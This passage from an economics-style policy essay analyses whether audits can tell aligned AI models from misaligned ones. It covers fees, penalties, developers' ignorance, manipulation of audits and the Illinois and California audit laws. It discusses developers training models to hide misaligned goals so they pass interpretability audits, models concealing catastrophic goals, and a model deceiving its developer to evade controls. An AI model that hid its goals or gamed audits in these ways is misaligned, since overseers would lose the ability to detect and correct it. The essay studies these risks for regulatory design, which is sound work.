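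*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) gives probationary employment as an example of this. The employer may have to give a permanent post to an employee who passes a formal assessment and dismiss one who definitively fails. The employer can choose how to test the employee, but can't ignore the result.

Even successful separation may not be worth the cost. Without audits, buyers in the example would use all 900 aligned models, which are worth 90,000 to them. With separation, they use only the 720 that pass, which are worth 72,000. Subtracting the 54,000 cost of the 900 audits leaves 18,000. If the fees reflect real work by auditors, the audits are worthwhile only if each misaligned model would otherwise have done more than 720 in damage, over seven times what an aligned one is worth. That much damage is plausible for a model that could sabotage a bank's systems but not for one that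 is slightly too flattering.

### Developers who don't know their models' goals

So far, each developer has known whether its model is aligned. In reality a developer may have no better idea than its customers. Suppose that every developer knows only that 90% of models are aligned. It expects to pass with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

If a pass pays 100 and a fail pays nothing, the developer expects to receive 76 from an audit that costs 60, a gain of 16. All 1,000 developers therefore submit, including the 100 whose models are misaligned. The audit result is still evidence of whether a model is aligned, but the decision to submit no longer is. The chance of misalignment after a pass is back at 5.3%.

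A regulator might still want the audit, because keeping out 60 of the 100 misaligned models is useful whatever the developers knew. But that benefit depends entirely on the audit's accuracy, not on developers choosing to stay away.

Ignorance also makes the binding rule more important. If developers know no more about their models than buyers do, declining an audit isn't a sign of misalignment, so a sensible buyer would pay 90 for an unaudited model. A developer that submits to an audit gets 94.7 with probability 0.76 and 75 with probability 0.24, for an average of 90, so it would spend 60 on the audit without raising its expected price.

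Most developers are probably somewhere between these extremes. They have run some tests and formed a view, which may be wrong. Let b be the probability that a developer assigns to its own model being aligned. It submits if b is at least

(c − lowest separating fee) / width of the range.

With no penalty, a fee of 60 lies halfway between 40 and 80, so a developer submits if it considers its model at least 50% likely to be aligned. That threshold rises to 83% with a penalty of 50 and to 100% with a penalty of 100.

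A suitable penalty can persuade a developer to act on a bad test result that only it has seen. Suppose a developer first runs its own audit, with the same pass rates as the official one and independent errors, and its model fails. The developer's confidence drops from 90% to 75%. It still submits the model if there is no penalty, but holds it back if the penalty is 50.

However, the penalty gives the developer little reason to audit its model internally before submitting it. Without an internal audit, the developer submits the model and expects to gain 4. With one, it submits only if the model passes, and its expected gain is about 5.2. An internal audit is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the developer, unless it could use the findings to repair the model.

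*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a seller who starts out knowing no more than the buyer and can investigate in secret, for free and as thoroughly as it likes. The rules of evidence then limit what the seller can claim, given what it has found. Escudé shows that if the seller can prove something better than the buyer's initial view, the buyer learns everything the seller has learned, and the seller influences the buyer by choosing what not to find out.

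For example, suppose a bank will deploy a model only if it is at least 95% likely to be aligned, its initial estimate is 90%, and a developer can prove whatever probability its investigation arrives at. To sell the most models, the developer would choose an investigation that clears every aligned model and as many misaligned ones as it can while keeping the cleared group 95% aligned. Of 1,000 models, 900 are aligned and 100 are misaligned, so the investigation clears all 900 aligned models and 47 misaligned ones. Those 47 get through even though the developer reports its findings honestly and the bank interprets them correctly. A more thorough investigation would have caught them, but the developer would have sold fewer models.

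Escudé finds that buyers do best when sellers can prove only conclusive good news. Under this rule, a developer that has established that its model is 95% likely to be aligned has nothing it can credibly show buyers. It can make a sale only by finding out for certain, so it investigates fully and reveals the answer. In the example, the bank gets the 900 aligned models and no others.

No interpretability audit can provide conclusive good news about a model's goals, so a bank that applied this rule literally would never buy anything. A looser version, in which a regulator accepts only the most searching audit available, may still be useful because a developer would gain nothing from commissioning a gentler one. Some minimum of proof is also necessary. Escudé shows that when a seller can't prove anything better than the buyer's initial view, there is always an equilibrium in which the seller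 investigates nothing and reveals nothing, and that no other equilibrium is better for the seller.

### Developers who manipulate the audit

A developer that knows its model is misaligned might train it further so that it passes more often, without removing the goal. Suppose that for an extra cost g it can make a misaligned model pass as often as an aligned one. Submitting a manipulated model then pays the same as submitting an aligned one, minus g. Separation requires this to be unprofitable too, so the width of the range of suitable fees becomes the smaller of

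(p_A − p_M) × (W + F) and g.

With a payment of 100, no penalty and a fee of 60, the developer of an aligned model expects to gain 20. Manipulation therefore has to cost at least 20 to deter the developer of a misaligned model. If it costs 10, that developer manipulates the model and expects to gain 10. Every developer then submits, and all models pass 80% of the time, so a pass is no better evidence of alignment than the developer's own claim.

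A larger penalty doesn't help in the way it did before. If manipulation costs 10, the fee must be between 70 and 80 with no penalty, and between 60 and 70 with a penalty of 50. The penalty moves the range but can't make it wider than 10.

Cetemen and Dilmé reach a similar conclusion about tests that continue over time. In their model, an employer has a worker on probation and chooses how intensively to look for conclusive evidence of good or bad quality. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost for as long as probation lasts. To stop this, the employer has to keep

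(rate of passes × gain from passing) + (rate of fails × loss from failing)

at or below the cost of imitation. Suppose a worker is better off by 10 if hired than if fired, and imitation costs 2 a month. If the employer looks equally hard for both kinds of evidence, conclusive results can arrive at a rate of at most 0.2 a month, so the average wait is five months. A more intensive test would make imitation worthwhile, and its results would then reveal nothing. When imitation is cheap and probation is expensive, the employer does best to skip testing and decide immediately.

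Higher stakes tighten this constraint, because a worker with more to gain has more reason to pretend. The same would apply if a regulator kept a model under review before approving it for a valuable market.

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how a regulator should design a test if it expects manipulation. Their main example is car emissions testing, where some manufacturers installed defeat devices, software that reduced a car's emissions during tests but not on the road. In the model, each car has a true score. The manufacturer can fake a higher score without the regulator seeing, but this costs the manufacturer more the further the fake score is from the true one.

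Suppose scores run from −10 to 10, only cars at 0 or above comply, and approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. If faking costs 0.1 per point, the best test approves only cars that appear to score 10. The maker of a car that scores exactly 0 would have to spend 1 to fake a 10, the full value of approval, and makers of worse cars would have to spend more. Makers of noncompliant cars therefore don't try to pass, while makers of compliant cars exaggerate their scores to win approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it helps the regulator make the right decisions.

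If faking costs 0.06 per point, the maker of a car just below 0 could reach the bar for 0.6 and come out 0.4 ahead. The regulator removes the incentive to fake by approving such a car 40% of the time when its maker tells the truth. A car that scores −5 is approved 10% of the time, and cars below about −6.7 are never approved. An optimal test approves some bad products by design, because their makers would otherwise cheat and be approved every time. If faking costs even less, the regulator also has to reject some compliant cars.

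This design may not work for AI models, because it relies on worse products being harder to pass off as good ones. Training a model to conceal a catastrophic goal may be no harder than training it to conceal a trivial one, in which case a stricter standard would not screen out the most dangerous models. The design would also force developers of aligned models to tune them to the auditor's tools, which could make the tools less informative.

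Unlike in the earlier model, the manufacturers can't decline the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a regulator that can bind itself to an approval rule does no better than one that can only choose the test. That makes sense when everybody takes the test, because a fail is then bad news and a decision-maker will want to act on it. Binding the regulator to a rule matters more when sellers choose whether to take the test, since that choice can make a fail look harmless.

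Their other remedy is to detect the manipulation. If the regulator can see how much a manufacturer has manipulated a test, it can discount good results accordingly, ideally on a scale with more than two outcomes. Detection helps most when manipulation is cheap. If manipulation is free, detection is the only way to learn anything from the test. An AI auditor might look for training runs whose main effect was to reduce what the audit's tools could find.

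When a developer trains a model in response to a failed audit, auditors could find it difficult to tell whether the training fixed the problem or only manipulated the result. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares sellers who fake their qualities, at a cost, with sellers who really improve them. If sellers can only fake, a regulator that wants to exclude every unqualified seller needs tests stricter than its true standard, which also exclude some qualified sellers. If sellers actually improve, the tests can match the true standard, because anyone who passes is good enough. Auditors could look for the original problem with tools that the developer didn't have during training, but if they find nothing, the tools might just have been too weak to detect it.

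Qiu and Shan also consider sellers who have to pass two tests. A bank might buy liquid assets before a test of its liquidity, then sell them before a test of its debts. Holding both tests at once prevents this. But when sellers fake their qualities, Qiu and Shan find that it is best to hold two strict tests one after the other, in a fixed order that everyone knows in advance. Strict tests turn away some qualified sellers, and more of them get through when the tests are held in sequence, because that is easier to pass. A developer that could retrain its model between a behavioural audit and an audit of the model's internals would have the same opportunity as the bank.

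Policy can raise the cost of cheating without changing the audit. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* proposes a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on the bounties America's financial regulator pays. These rewards would cover reports of a laboratory deceptively choosing which model to show auditors, among other offences. Suppose manipulation costs a developer 10, and there is a 30% chance that an employee will report it and trigger a fine of 100. The expected cost of manipulation rises to 40, more than the 20 needed to separate developers.

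### Whether buyers can read the report

The model assumes that everyone can tell a pass from a fail. Real audit reports contain qualifications, and a bank may misinterpret them. Suppose buyers mistake a pass for a fail, or a fail for a pass, with probability e. A model that passes with probability p then *appears* to pass with probability

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e.

If buyers misread 20% of reports (e = 0.2), aligned models appear to pass 68% of the time and misaligned ones 44%. With a payment of 100 and no penalty, the range of fees that separates developers shrinks from 40–80 to 44–68. A fee of 60 still separates them, but once buyers misread more than a third of reports, developers of aligned models no longer expect to recover that fee, and nobody submits a model.

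Misreading has a different effect when buyers update freely. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a firm that knows its own value and can pay to publish it, but investors see the published figure with random error. If investors saw the figure exactly, the firms with the worst news would stay silent to save money. Because of the error, a weak firm that publishes looks somewhat like the better firms that publish, while silence marks it as one of the worst. Every firm publishes if the cost is low enough. Even a tiny error allows an equilibrium in which nearly all firms publish, whatever the cost.

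Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Critics call these ratings expensive and unreliable, but many large firms buy them anyway, partly because not having one looks bad. The same could happen with audits of AI models. If nearly every developer had a certificate from an interpretability audit, the reason might be only that developers were afraid to be without one, so it would not show that the audits were informative.

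Bertomeu and colleagues also find that a firm that doesn't yet know its own value prefers a noisy system if it can privately control the amount of error. A developer may likewise prefer a long report with many qualifications to a clear verdict. If a rule pays only for a pass, the verdict has to be clear enough for a court to enforce, so the auditor should state it in one word and put the qualifications elsewhere.

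### What the law attaches to a failed audit

Illinois comes closest to providing the binding consequences that separation needs. In July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

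These audits examine the developer's conduct. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. In the text that the state senate passed, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. The auditor does not assess the model's goals, so a developer with a misaligned model could receive an excellent report if it had followed its own procedures.

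Some of the Illinois General Assembly's provisions would be useful in an audit of goals. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, which makes it harder to hide a bad one. But the developer may first remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, which in an interpretability audit could include much of the evidence.

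The Act requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to evade its controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But the Senate's text excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so an auditor who provoked a model into revealing a hidden goal would not have triggered this duty.

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception protects a developer that is sincerely wrong about its model, which seems fair. But it also means a developer takes less legal risk in making a claim if it has avoided finding out whether the claim is true.

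A developer could use the Act to bind itself by promising in its framework not to release any model that fails an independent audit of its goals. Releasing such a model would then break both the framework and the law. The promise would be fairly weak, because the developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are also small compared with what a pass could be worth. The state's attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Suppose, contrary to the actual law, that every failed audit of a model's goals cost the developer $3 million, and that a pass was worth $50 million, a tenth of the revenue at which the main duties begin. With p_M at 0.4, a developer with a misaligned model would expect to earn $20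 million from submitting it and lose $1.8 million in penalties, so it would submit the model unless the audit cost more than $18.2 million. If the audit cost $1 million, the penalty would have to be about $32 million to deter the developer.

Before the bill became law, the law firm Akerman described it as a transparency requirement that leaves judgement to the public, or "buyer beware". This matches the case in the model where buyers see a report and update their beliefs, and separation fails. A stricter law would need a definition of failure that auditors could apply consistently. According to CBS News, the industry group TechNet objected that even the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That objection would be much stronger against a law that punished developers for their models' goals, because analysts of the same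 model often disagree.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the law establishes how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors. Whether a model complies with state law is a different question from what its goals are.

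An earlier draft of SB 813 might have rewarded developers for passing. Pillsbury, another law firm, advised clients to consider whether the draft would let a certified developer use its certificate as a defence in court. Such a defence would work like W in the model, since a developer would get it only by passing. It could be worth far more than $3 million to a developer facing a large lawsuit. But without a matching penalty for failure or an expensive audit, it would also attract developers of misaligned models, and 40% of them would pass and gain legal protection.
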